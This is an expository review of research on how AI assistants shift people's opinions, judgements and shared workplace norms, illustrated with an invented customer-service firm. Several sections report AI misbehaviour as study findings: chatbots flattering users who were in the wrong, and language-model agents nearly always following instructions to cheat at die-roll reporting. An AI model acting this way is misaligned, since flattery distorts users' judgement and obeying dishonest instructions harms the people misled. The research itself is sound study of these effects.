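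Every team worked with an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the voices made teams more or less cohesive than they would have been without one. The voice was also present throughout, so people who adopted its terms were aligning with a current participant, which is not spillover in the strict sense. Riedl and colleagues accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably have similar effects. They think an AI system differs mainly in its scale and in how hard it is to check everything it writes.

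### AI-favoured words in podcasts

Recordings of public speech can show how word use changes over years. To find out which words ChatGPT uses unusually often, Yakura and colleagues had OpenAI's models polish texts that people had written, and compared word frequencies before and after. "Delve" ranked at or near the top. They then tracked such words in 824,634 podcast episodes that an audio classifier had labelled unscripted. To estimate how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose combined use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

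Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcasts containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the evidence for education was weaker, and the share fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that words such as "significant" were becoming more common in both machine-learning papers and conference talks, although speakers often prepare talks in advance.

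Use of "delve" later fell, and by early 2026 it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 30% below in business ones, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than before. The fall began around the time "delve" became widely known as a sign of AI text and OpenAI made a newer model free. Speakers may have begun avoiding a word that made them sound like a chatbot. Staff at a firm could also avoid a phrase that everybody recognises as the assistant's, but a promise to look into something is much less noticeable than "delve".

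These trends are very weak evidence of what people believe. It isn't clear from the podcasts which speakers used ChatGPT, and some may have picked up its words from articles or from other people. More importantly, "delve" is a neutral word, so someone can say it every day without changing their opinions. People can also adopt a chatbot's view of a subject and express it entirely in their own words.

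### Writing with an opinionated assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an assistant's text changes what people think by surveying 1,506 people in the United States. Each participant wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others had an autocomplete tool, built on the early language model GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Suggestions appeared about a second and a half after a writer paused.

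Writers with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the assistant's side in a given sentence. Convenience explains some of this, since those who finished quickly moved further towards the assistant's position, but those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences also moved towards it. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and accepted only 11.5% whole, so most were not simply accepting whatever the assistant suggested.

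In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. That is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted opinion by 0.19 in the other direction. With the standard deviation of 15 points used earlier, a shift of 0.2 would be 3 points, which happens to equal the illustrative monthly dose. This suggests that a strongly slanted assistant could conceivably have an effect of 3 points, at least in the minutes after someone has written with it. The study had no later follow-up, so it gives no figure for retention.

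A newer study from the same research group, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell, extended the result to other topics. It appeared in Science Advances in March 2026 and had more than 2,500 participants. Its questions covered topics including standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that attitudes moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. They also moved among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

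The most popular explanation for these shifts is the "saying-is-believing" effect, long known to psychologists, in which people who argue for a position come to hold it more strongly. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* gives this as the researchers' explanation, and adds that the suggestions had a stronger effect than the same kind of argument presented ready-made. But the effect doesn't easily explain the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, because they had not said what the AI proposed, at least not in its words. They may have put its ideas into their own words, as the writers in the study by Bhat and colleagues often did, or they may simply have been persuaded by what they read. If reading is enough, an employee who rewrites every AI draft is nearly as exposed to the AI's influence as one who sends the drafts unchanged.

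### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

Few participants noticed the slant. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of those whose assistant agreed with them said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those whose assistant disagreed with them, 30% said this, but more than half still called it balanced. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that about three-quarters of participants in the 2026 study also called the assistant balanced.

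Some participants were warned before writing that the AI would be biased and others were told afterwards, but "nothing helped", Naaman told Scientific American. This differs from some research on chatbots that argue openly, such as the study in which a general warning before a chat gave people some protection. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. The model was less persuasive to those who first read that its training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed.

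A warning of that kind gives people a particular reason to distrust the speaker before a conversation in which they can see someone trying to change their mind. Someone writing with an AI tool has no such opponent. The tool's ideas appear in the middle of her own sentence, and a general notice that the tool may be biased doesn't tell her which of them to doubt. This is only a plausible reading, because it compares different studies on different topics. If it is right, a notice above the text box would do little for the staff of the invented firm, and telling them that the drafts tend to leave out who was at fault might do more.

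### From public debates to office letters

The assistants in these experiments were far more one-sided than the ones most people use. In the 2023 study, raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported its assigned side. Ordinary models also have leanings. *IssueBench* (2025) compiled about 2.5 million writing requests on 212 political issues, based on real users' requests, and found that the models it tested had strikingly similar biases on most of the issues. An employee is therefore likely to encounter some slant, though usually a milder one than in the experiments.

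Office drafts are also longer than autocomplete suggestions, and research reviewed in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) suggests that paragraphs influence opinions more than short phrases do. But someone who receives a complete letter writes less of it herself, which should weaken any effect that depends on stating the view in her own words.

The biggest difference is probably that participants in the experiments wrote about their own beliefs, whereas a customer-service employee writes on behalf of the firm. She can repeatedly thank customers for their patience without forming any view about patience, and she may treat an evasive apology the same way, as something her job requires her to write. The drafts could then leave her opinion unchanged at 80 but convince her that the firm expects evasive apologies, and expectations of that kind sustain a norm.

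## How people take over an AI's judgements and standards of conduct

An employee can learn what her firm seems to expect without anyone stating a rule. Suppose a firm's AI assistant drafts letters to customers, admitting fault when the refund would be small and promising an investigation when it would be large. Nobody instructed it to do this, and the pattern may come from old letters in the firm's archive. After working with a few hundred of these drafts, an employee may do the same on the telephone without knowing where she learned it.

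To learn an AI's standard, an employee needs only to see enough cases where its answers follow a pattern. Colleagues' answers provide examples too, but colleagues may answer the same complaint differently, which makes any pattern harder to see. An AI's answers tend to vary less. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) suggests that this consistency helps people learn quickly from AI, whether or not what they learn is correct.

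### How a small bias grows

In experiments with 1,401 participants in all, researchers traced a bias from people to an AI and on to other people. In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

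The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When a program can't predict an answer from the faces, it does best by guessing the more common answer. The researchers confirmed this with two artificial sets of answers, both tilted towards "sad" by 3 percentage points. The program reproduced the 3-point tilt when the answers were otherwise correct, but called every group of faces sad when the answers were otherwise random.

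Another 50 people then judged 300 sets with the program's help. For each set, they gave a first answer before seeing the program's, and could then change it. Working alone beforehand, they had called 49.9% of sets sad. With the program, 50.7% of their first answers were "sad" in the first block of 50 trials, and 61.4% were by the sixth. They had learned to lean towards "sad" from the program's earlier answers, without being told to.

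A comparison group went through the same procedure with answers from other people, and their judgements did not change detectably (50.6% sad before, 51.5% during). However, this group had less bias to pick up, because the human answers leaned towards "sad" by about 5 points and the program's by about 15. The result therefore doesn't mean that people generally learn less from other people than from programs.

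Participants' beliefs about the source also mattered. Those who saw the program's answers but thought they came from a person reached 55.3% in the last block. Those who saw human answers labelled as an AI's reached 54.6%, although human answers had produced no detectable bias when labelled correctly. The label had an even larger effect on how often people changed their answers. They did so in about 32% of disagreements with a supposed AI, whether or not it was one, but in 11% to 17% of disagreements with a supposed person.

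Glickman and Sharot call this process a feedback loop, but they tested only one round of it. They did not train a second program on the last group's answers, so the experiment does not show how far the bias would have grown.

In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Before seeing the pictures, participants asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces chose a white man 32% of the time. After seeing them, they chose a white man 38% of the time, while the choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns hardly changed. The pictures included no statement about who becomes a financial manager. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these changes last.

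### Errors that remain without the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Participants examined images of tissue for signs of an invented disease. A sample was diseased if it had more dark cells than light ones, and healthy if it had more light cells. (Half of the participants learned the opposite rule.) Some participants also saw recommendations that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's. These were correct for 50 of the 60 samples, but they wrongly labelled every sample with 40% dark cells as diseased.

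The task was easy enough that people working alone rarely made mistakes. In an experiment with 199 participants, those working alone misclassified 6% of the 40%-dark samples, compared with 35% among those who saw the AI's recommendations. Everyone then worked without the AI. The error rate fell to 18% in the previously assisted group and was 5% in the other group, so a little under half of the gap remained. In a further experiment with 197 participants, the assisted group's error rate fell only slightly, from 37% to 33%.

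The researchers offer two explanations. People who had been relying on the AI may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from it. Samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells help to distinguish between these explanations. Participants had never seen such samples with the AI, so they had no recommendation to remember, and the instructions gave no answer either. Those who had used the AI still classified more of them in the direction of its bias (2.9 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for the others). This suggests that they had learned a rule, but it may only have been that the disease was common, since the AI had called 40 of the 60 samples diseased.

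Noticing the AI's mistakes did not reliably protect people from its influence. In the last experiment, 81% of participants said they had detected errors in its advice. Practising without the AI did not reliably protect people either. Those who first did the task alone misclassified 7% of the samples that were 40% dark, but this rose to 37% once the AI's recommendations appeared.

Warnings worked better in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, than they did for people writing with opinionated autocomplete. Participants acquired less bias when the AI's error rate was stressed than when its accuracy was, and a general warning about errors also helped. But warned participants with the AI still made more errors than people without it. Warnings may help more in this task because a suspicious participant can check the cells,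 whereas a reader has nothing comparable to check when a draft implies that a firm should be slow to admit fault.

Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but in their 2023 experiments the unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one. The nearest evidence from real work is a case study cited in their 2026 paper. In it, a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. The case study's researchers believe the clinicians had guessed the model's criteria and adopted them.

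### A fairness game that trains an AI

Norms concern how people treat each other. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied conduct with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects the division. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Rejecting a low offer costs money, but people often do it because the offer seems unfair.

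The first experiment used data from 213 people, who each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6. The researchers told about half of them that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. Those people rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did, but treated higher offers much the same. A second experiment found the same behaviour in people training an AI that only others would meet, so they were not simply preparing a more generous opponent for themselves. However, they gave up little money, because the bonus was 5% of the winnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $2 offer could cost a player at most 10 cents.

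Treiman, Ho and Kool extended their earlier work to five studies in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). Their university, WashU, reports that players kept insisting on fair offers after learning that their decisions no longer trained an AI. Ho calls the shift "habitual" in *Role Reversals* (Communications of the ACM).

During the training, players had a second reason to reject unfair offers, which was to teach the AI. That is enough to explain their behaviour at the time. But the behaviour continued after the training ended, when that reason no longer applied, which suggests that something in the players had changed. Ho calls this a habit, which seems more accurate than calling it a norm, because the published accounts describe choices about money, not what players expected of one another.

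The AI in these studies also gave no advice. People became stricter about fairness because they believed a machine would learn from them. Something similar could happen at the invented firm if managers told staff that the assistant learns from their corrections. An employee who normally lets evasive apologies pass might start correcting them, and might then become less tolerant of evasive apologies in general. No study has tested this in an office.

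### Dishonesty when machines do the reporting

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found an effect in the other direction. Participants rolled a die in private ten times and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how participants instructed the machine.

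| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

More people asked for a lie the less precisely they had to describe it. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that most people dislike seeing themselves as liars, and turning a dial towards profit feels less like lying than writing "if I roll a 2, report a 6". The 15% figure may exaggerate the difference, because the dial had seven settings and only the most accurate one counted as honest. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

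This is good evidence that a changed situation affected people's behaviour, but not much evidence about their norms. The researchers assigned people to the different methods at random, so the groups presumably had similar standards of honesty beforehand. The published comparisons don't test whether people who had cheated through a machine became more willing to lie in person. Such spillover would matter a great deal to a firm.

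In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for AI agents built on language models. They did not request significantly more cheating from the AI agents than from the human agents. About half of the human agents refused when asked to cheat as much as possible, even though obeying paid better, while the AI agents nearly always complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the AI agents' cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

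Members of an organisation learn its norms partly through refusals. A manager who asks an employee to write a letter blaming a courier for the firm's own delay may learn from an awkward silence that the employee disapproves. If he asks an AI assistant that just writes the letter, no one objects, and after enough such letters he may come to believe that nobody minds. This is an inference from the experiment, which did not measure what people learned from being refused.

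### Advice that takes the user's side

People also consult AI about their own conduct, for example after a quarrel, and are often told they were right. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It arises partly because users reward it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

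Three experiments with 2,405 participants measured the effect of such replies. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

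| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 2.07 points higher | 1.34 points lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | 1.55 points higher | 1.04 points lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 1.03 points higher | 0.49 points lower |

Each figure compares people who got sycophantic advice with people who got non-sycophantic advice. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because participants already had a view of what had happened. In those conflicts, the sycophantic chatbot still raised people's sense of being in the right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%.

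These comparisons don't show how much of the difference comes from flattery, because every participant received advice of one kind or the other. A reply that tells people they were at fault may make them more apologetic than no advice would, which would widen the gap. The experiments also measured intentions only minutes after a single exchange, so they don't show how much of the effect lasts.

A friendly tone made no detectable difference to either outcome, and neither did telling people that the reply came from a human. The second result differs from that of the face experiments, in which people deferred more to a supposed AI. People may think a machine is better at judging faces, but they may not much care where advice comes from when it supports what they already wanted to believe.

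The researchers also looked for an explanation in the chatbots' replies. In an earlier version of the paper, with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Someone who receives many replies like this may lose the habit of asking how a dispute looked to the other person. At the invented firm, an employee could ask the assistant whether she had been too harsh with a customer or a colleague. If the colleague asks too, both may become more certain that they were right.

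Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. That makes repeated exposure more likely, but no participant in these experiments had a second conversation. Dohnány et al. theorise that in extended use a chatbot's tendencies and a user's own biases can reinforce each other, leading vulnerable people to hold harmful beliefs more firmly. They did not test this in an experiment.

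### Flagged conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, studied ordinary use by analysing about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, all from its consumer service, Claude.ai. It looked for what it calls disempowerment, where talking to Claude makes someone's beliefs less accurate, moves their value judgements away from those they really hold, or leads them to act against their own values.

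The researchers saw only conversations, so they couldn't tell whether any of this had happened. Instead, they measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. They filtered out purely technical conversations, had a Claude model rate the rest from "none" to "severe", and checked its ratings against people's ratings.

| Type of potential | Example | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
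|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's self-diagnosis without caveats | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | Claude tells a user what to prioritise in a relationship | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | Claude writes a message to a relative, ready to send | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The examples illustrate each type, and not all of them are in the severe category. Users usually asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and seldom questioned the answer. Sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude might have distorted a belief.

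Anthropic examined the trend using conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because it keeps other conversations only for a limited time. In that sample, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic says it can't tell why. Claude's users may have changed, the same users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters, or different people may have been leaving ratings.

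Users rated conversations more favourably than usual when the conversations had moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. They gave lower ratings than usual when there were signs that they had acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message that did not reflect their own values, and some wrote that they regretted it. But people who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversation favourably, presumably because they didn't know the belief was false. A firm that judges its assistant by user ratings could therefore miss this type of error.

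If 10,000 employees each have one conversation with an assistant on 250 working days a year, they have 2.5 million conversations a year. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, about 1,900 of these would be flagged as having severe potential to distort beliefs. The invented firm, with 200 employees, would have 50,000 conversations a year, with about 38 of them flagged.

Those figures would be poor forecasts for either organisation, because the rate comes from consumer conversations and varies greatly by subject. Anthropic found disempowerment potential in about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 1.2% of those about business and finance, and almost none about software. Office use would probably produce fewer flags. It would also be harder to define what should be flagged, because a complete, ready-to-send message may be a warning sign in a quarrel with a relative but is what a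 customer-service assistant is meant to produce.

A flag also doesn't show that anyone was harmed. The user may have ignored the advice or checked it with a doctor. When something is rare, even an accurate rater produces many false alarms. For example, if the rater wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, a hypothetical rate, those errors would account for about 1,250 of the 1,900 flags.

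The cases this method doesn't flag may matter more for cumulative influence than the ones it does. A polite draft that promises to look into a complaint would probably be rated "none", as would each of a thousand similar drafts. Anthropic notes that its safeguards mostly work on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

### Learning better judgement

People can also learn better judgement from an AI. Glickman and Sharot showed this in an experiment where 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. Participants worked in turn with an algorithm that was always correct, one whose estimates were about 25 percentage points too high, and one that made large random errors. They gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

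When people worked with the accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. It did not fall significantly with either of the other algorithms, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the accurate algorithm. Their error fell by 3.6 points on average, and they kept improving from block to block. People who worked only with the biased algorithm became steadily more biased.

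In the month-long misinformation study, by contrast, reliable help from a chatbot did not make people better at spotting fake news on their own. The tasks may explain the difference. Estimating dots is a single skill, and participants saw the correct answer after every attempt. Fake stories may have little in common with each other, so there is less of a rule to learn.

It probably also matters whether people still judge for themselves. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses "AI delegation" to mean basing an important decision on an AI's answer with little checking or thought. It concludes that there is too little evidence to know how common this is, because most studies ask people about their intentions or habits rather than observing their decisions. An employee who decides how to answer a complaint before opening the AI's draft is in much the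 same position as the participants who estimated the dots, whereas one who starts from the draft has no answer of her own to compare with it.

People may also misjudge what they have learned from an AI. Participants in the dots experiment thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally. An assistant at the invented firm might teach staff which complaints have a legal deadline and not to state in letters whose fault a mistake was. Staff would probably credit the assistant with the first lesson, but might think of the second as their own judgement.

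## How individual shifts become shared norms

Even if each of the invented firm's 200 employees separately came to prefer letters that leave out whose fault a mistake was, the firm would not yet have a norm of writing them, because employees might still expect candid letters from each other. Yasseri and colleagues likewise distinguish between habits that people carry over from using AI and stable social norms, which also require shared expectations and reinforcement over many interactions.

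Shirado and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people remotely drive robotic vehicles in a task that required repeated coordination. Steering assistance made drivers less likely to return each other's concessions, and the effect continued after the researchers turned the assistance off. The drivers may have come to expect less of each other, or they may just have got out of the habit of giving way.

### Agreement from a common source

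When many employees consult the same AI assistant, their views come to resemble each other even if they never talk. Two employees who each asked it about a difficult complaint may later find that they agree. Each is likely to treat the other's agreement as independent confirmation, although both answers came from the same system.

A small example shows how this affects a majority vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that the assistant and an employee working alone are each right 70% of the time. The table gives the chance that the majority is right. In the middle row, each employee has a 50% chance of repeating the assistant's answer and otherwise judges alone.

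| How employees reach their answers | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges alone | 84% | 98% |
| Each has an even chance of repeating the assistant's answer | 75% | 72% |
| Everyone repeats the assistant's answer | 70% | 70% |

A majority vote can correct mistakes that voters make independently, but not a mistake that most of them share. In the middle row, adding voters even makes the result slightly worse, because the assistant's answer nearly always wins in a large group.

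Unanimity is even more misleading. If two answers seemed equally likely beforehand and five people who judged alone all chose the same one, the odds that they are right are about 69 to 1. If all five repeated the assistant, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as for one person. Employees would see five matching answers in both cases.

The example assumes the assistant is no more accurate than an employee. An assistant that was right 90% of the time would be more accurate than a group of five independent employees, but less accurate than a group of 25. Colleagues who word their questions differently may also get different answers, which would make their errors less alike. But Yasseri and colleagues cite evidence that language models reduce the variation between people's contributions, and warn that several AI-assisted contributions may provide less diversity than one would expect from their number.

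How candid to be with customers is partly a question of values, so a majority can't simply be right or wrong about it. Here a common source could matter more because of how it affects what people believe about each other. An employee who hears five colleagues recommend promising an investigation may conclude that people at the firm think this way and would expect the same of her. But her colleagues may have no strong opinion and just be repeating what they read that morning.

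### Averaging opinions with an AI that never changes

Colleagues also influence each other directly. The simplest mathematical account of this is the DeGroot model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which each person's new opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

x(t + 1) = W x(t)

Here x(t) lists everyone's opinions in week t, and W is a table of weights in which each row adds up to 1. An employee might give 90% of the weight to her own opinion and divide the rest among her teammates. Everyone eventually agrees if each employee influences every other, directly or through others, and people give some weight to their own opinions.

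Adding an AI that influences others but never updates eventually brings everyone in the model to the AI's position. Suppose the AI stays at 50, the view implied by the invented firm's drafts, while average staff opinion starts at 80 and closes 2% of the remaining gap each week. The gap after t weeks is 30 × 0.98^t, so it halves in about 34 weeks. A smaller weight on the AI would only slow this, because nothing else in the model pulls opinion in a consistent direction.

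Employees who never use the assistant would also end up at 50, because they listen to colleagues who use it. If only half the staff used it and opinions mixed freely each week, closing half the gap would take about 69 weeks instead of 34.

People do not usually give up their views so completely. The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds a pull back towards each person's original opinion. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) writes it as

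x(t + 1) = (I − Θ) W x(t) + Θ x(0)

where x(0) lists the original opinions, I is the identity matrix, and Θ contains each person's stubbornness, from 0 to 1. A person with a stubbornness of 1 never moves, which also describes the unchanging AI.

Suppose that every week the staff's average opinion moves 2% of the way towards the AI's 50 and 3% of the way back towards the original 80. It eventually settles at 68, where 2% of the 18-point gap to the AI's view equals 3% of the 12-point gap to the original view. That is 40% of the way from 80 to 50, because the AI's 2% is 40% of the combined 5%.

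| Average support for admitting faults at once | 34 weeks | 1 year | 2 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull back | 65.1 | 60.5 | 53.7 | 50 |
| 3% weekly pull back | 70.1 | 68.8 | 68.1 | 68 |

These percentages are invented. As with different retention rates, a survey in the first few months would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

Two firms with an average of 68 could also differ widely in how much their employees agree. Suppose that 160 employees start at 100 and 40 start at zero. If employees give the remaining 95% of the weight to the average opinion of the whole staff, the first group ends at 68.6 and the second at 65.6, so their views are similar. If they give that 95% to their own current opinion instead, the groups end at 80 and 20, although the average is still 68.

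The limit of 68 also depends on people staying attached to their initial opinions. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) describes a version for repeated discussions, in which people begin each discussion attached to the opinion they held at the end of the last one. If the invented firm's staff came to regard 68 as their own view in this way, stubbornness would slow the shift but not stop it, and the next round would take them to 60.8 and the one after to 56.5.

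Attachment to original views may protect a group from errors. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) simulated groups of AI agents whose language models distorted their opinions when putting them into words. In groups that simply averaged opinions, the distortion compounded until the agents confidently agreed on a wrong answer. Groups whose agents stayed attached to their first opinions resisted most of the distortion.

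Both models leave out a great deal. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) notes that people give more weight to those who already agree with them, whereas DeGroot's weights stay the same however far apart two people are. If weights depended on agreement, a firm could split into lasting camps. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) proves that in both models, opinions always stay within the range of the starting opinions. Neither model can therefore represent colleagues who keep agreeing with each other and become more extreme than any of them was at first.

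The models track what people think but not what they believe others think, which is the most important omission for norms. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* points out that a norm can lag behind private opinion.

### Committed minorities and tipping points

A norm that lags behind opinion may change suddenly. People who would prefer a new practice keep following the old one as long as they expect disapproval for breaking it, but each person who switches makes switching easier for the next. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler tested a theory of this kind in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, where participants' preferences shifted gradually. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), which reviews this research, credits them with showing that a population's tipping point can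 be predicted from its measurable features.

A small group that never compromises can also cause such a change. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants in random pairs each typed a name for a pictured face, earning money if the two names matched and losing money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own pairs' choices, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

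The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. When the confederates made up less than 25% of a group, on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the final round. When they made up 25% to 31%, most of the other members adopted it in every group. The largest minority that failed to change the norm was 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

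Centola and colleagues explain the sharp threshold with a model in which people choose the name that would have earned them the most in their recent encounters, about 12 on average. A person has roughly a 1 in 1,500 chance of having met the new name in most of her last 12 encounters if 15% of the group uses it, and about a 1 in 70 chance if 25% does. Each person who switches raises that chance for everyone else, so once the minority is large enough, the change becomes self-sustaining.

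Centola and colleagues say that their 25% figure is not a general law. It depends on how many past interactions people consider, and their participants had no reason to care which name the group adopted. In their model, a bias towards the established name raised the threshold only slightly. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, cite estimates from 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes to 40% for conventions about gender in corporate leadership. In their own simulations, which contained only AI agents, the share of agents needed to change a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the language model and on which convention the group already had.

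An assistant that every employee consults resembles Centola's confederates in some ways. The size of the minority mattered in the game because it determined how often people met the new name, which was about one encounter in four with a 25% minority. The assistant is only one participant among 201, but an employee could easily get a quarter of her examples of how to answer a complaint from it. If the assistant has no memory of corrections, it will also keep producing the same kind of draft however often staff rewrite it, just as the confederates kept using the new name.

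The incentives are different, however. Participants in the game lost money whenever they failed to match a partner, whereas an employee who rejects an assistant's draft loses only a few minutes. She also has no reason to think the assistant will disapprove of her, and giving up a belief in candour may trouble her more than renaming a face would.

The employees who send drafts unedited are probably a better match for the confederates. If 50 of the 200 do this, a quarter of the firm's letters will follow the assistant's style whatever everyone else writes. Colleagues who read those letters will see the new style coming from people rather than software. This could tip the firm's norm only if employees saw each other's letters and felt some pressure to write alike, for example because customers complained about inconsistent answers.

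### Groups that include AI agents

In the more recent *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how a convention forms when some members of a group are AI agents. They formed groups of 24 from people and agents built on the language model Qwen. In each of 40 rounds, random pairs described the same ambiguous shape in one sentence, and they earned more the more similar their sentences were. Participants knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many. The researchers measured how similar the group's descriptions were in the last round.

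| Share of AI agents | People in the group | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 8.0% higher than with no agents |
| 33.3% | 16 | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 12 | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | 6 | 0.725, or about 4% higher |

Groups with few agents and groups with many both converged strongly, but on different kinds of description. Common words included "rabbit" and "sit" when 12.5% of members were agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" when 75% were. People in the 75% group also agreed less with their group's final description, even though they had helped to produce it. A group can apparently settle on a convention that its human members don't much like, because each of them gains by matching the others.

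Chen and colleagues also varied the agents' stubbornness in groups that were one-third agents. Agents told to keep their own wording made the group's final descriptions 9.6% less similar than ordinary agents did, but had more influence on the ideas in those descriptions. Agents that readily copied their partners had less influence on the ideas and did not significantly affect similarity. Stubbornness may therefore give an assistant more influence while making it harder for the group to agree.

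These results are preliminary because, judging by the participant numbers, the study appears to have tested only one group at each share of agents. Some groups of people agree more easily than others, so the differences in the table could partly reflect who happened to be in each group. Chen and colleagues also report that agents making up a third of a group contributed 60.7% of its final words, but their formula already adjusts for the number of agents. A score of 50% would mean the agents had contributed exactly their share, so they had more than their share of influence, but by less than comparing 60.7% with a third suggests.

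People in the study were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. That resistance might not carry over to other kinds of behaviour. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that, in a game about contributing to a group, cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on whether members were labelled as AI. But participants saw only anonymous totals, so they had little opportunity to respond to individual members.

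### AI as a mediator

AI can also help a group find out what its members already agree on. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), which Chen and colleagues cite, an AI mediator drafted statements of common ground from participants' written opinions and revised them in response to criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

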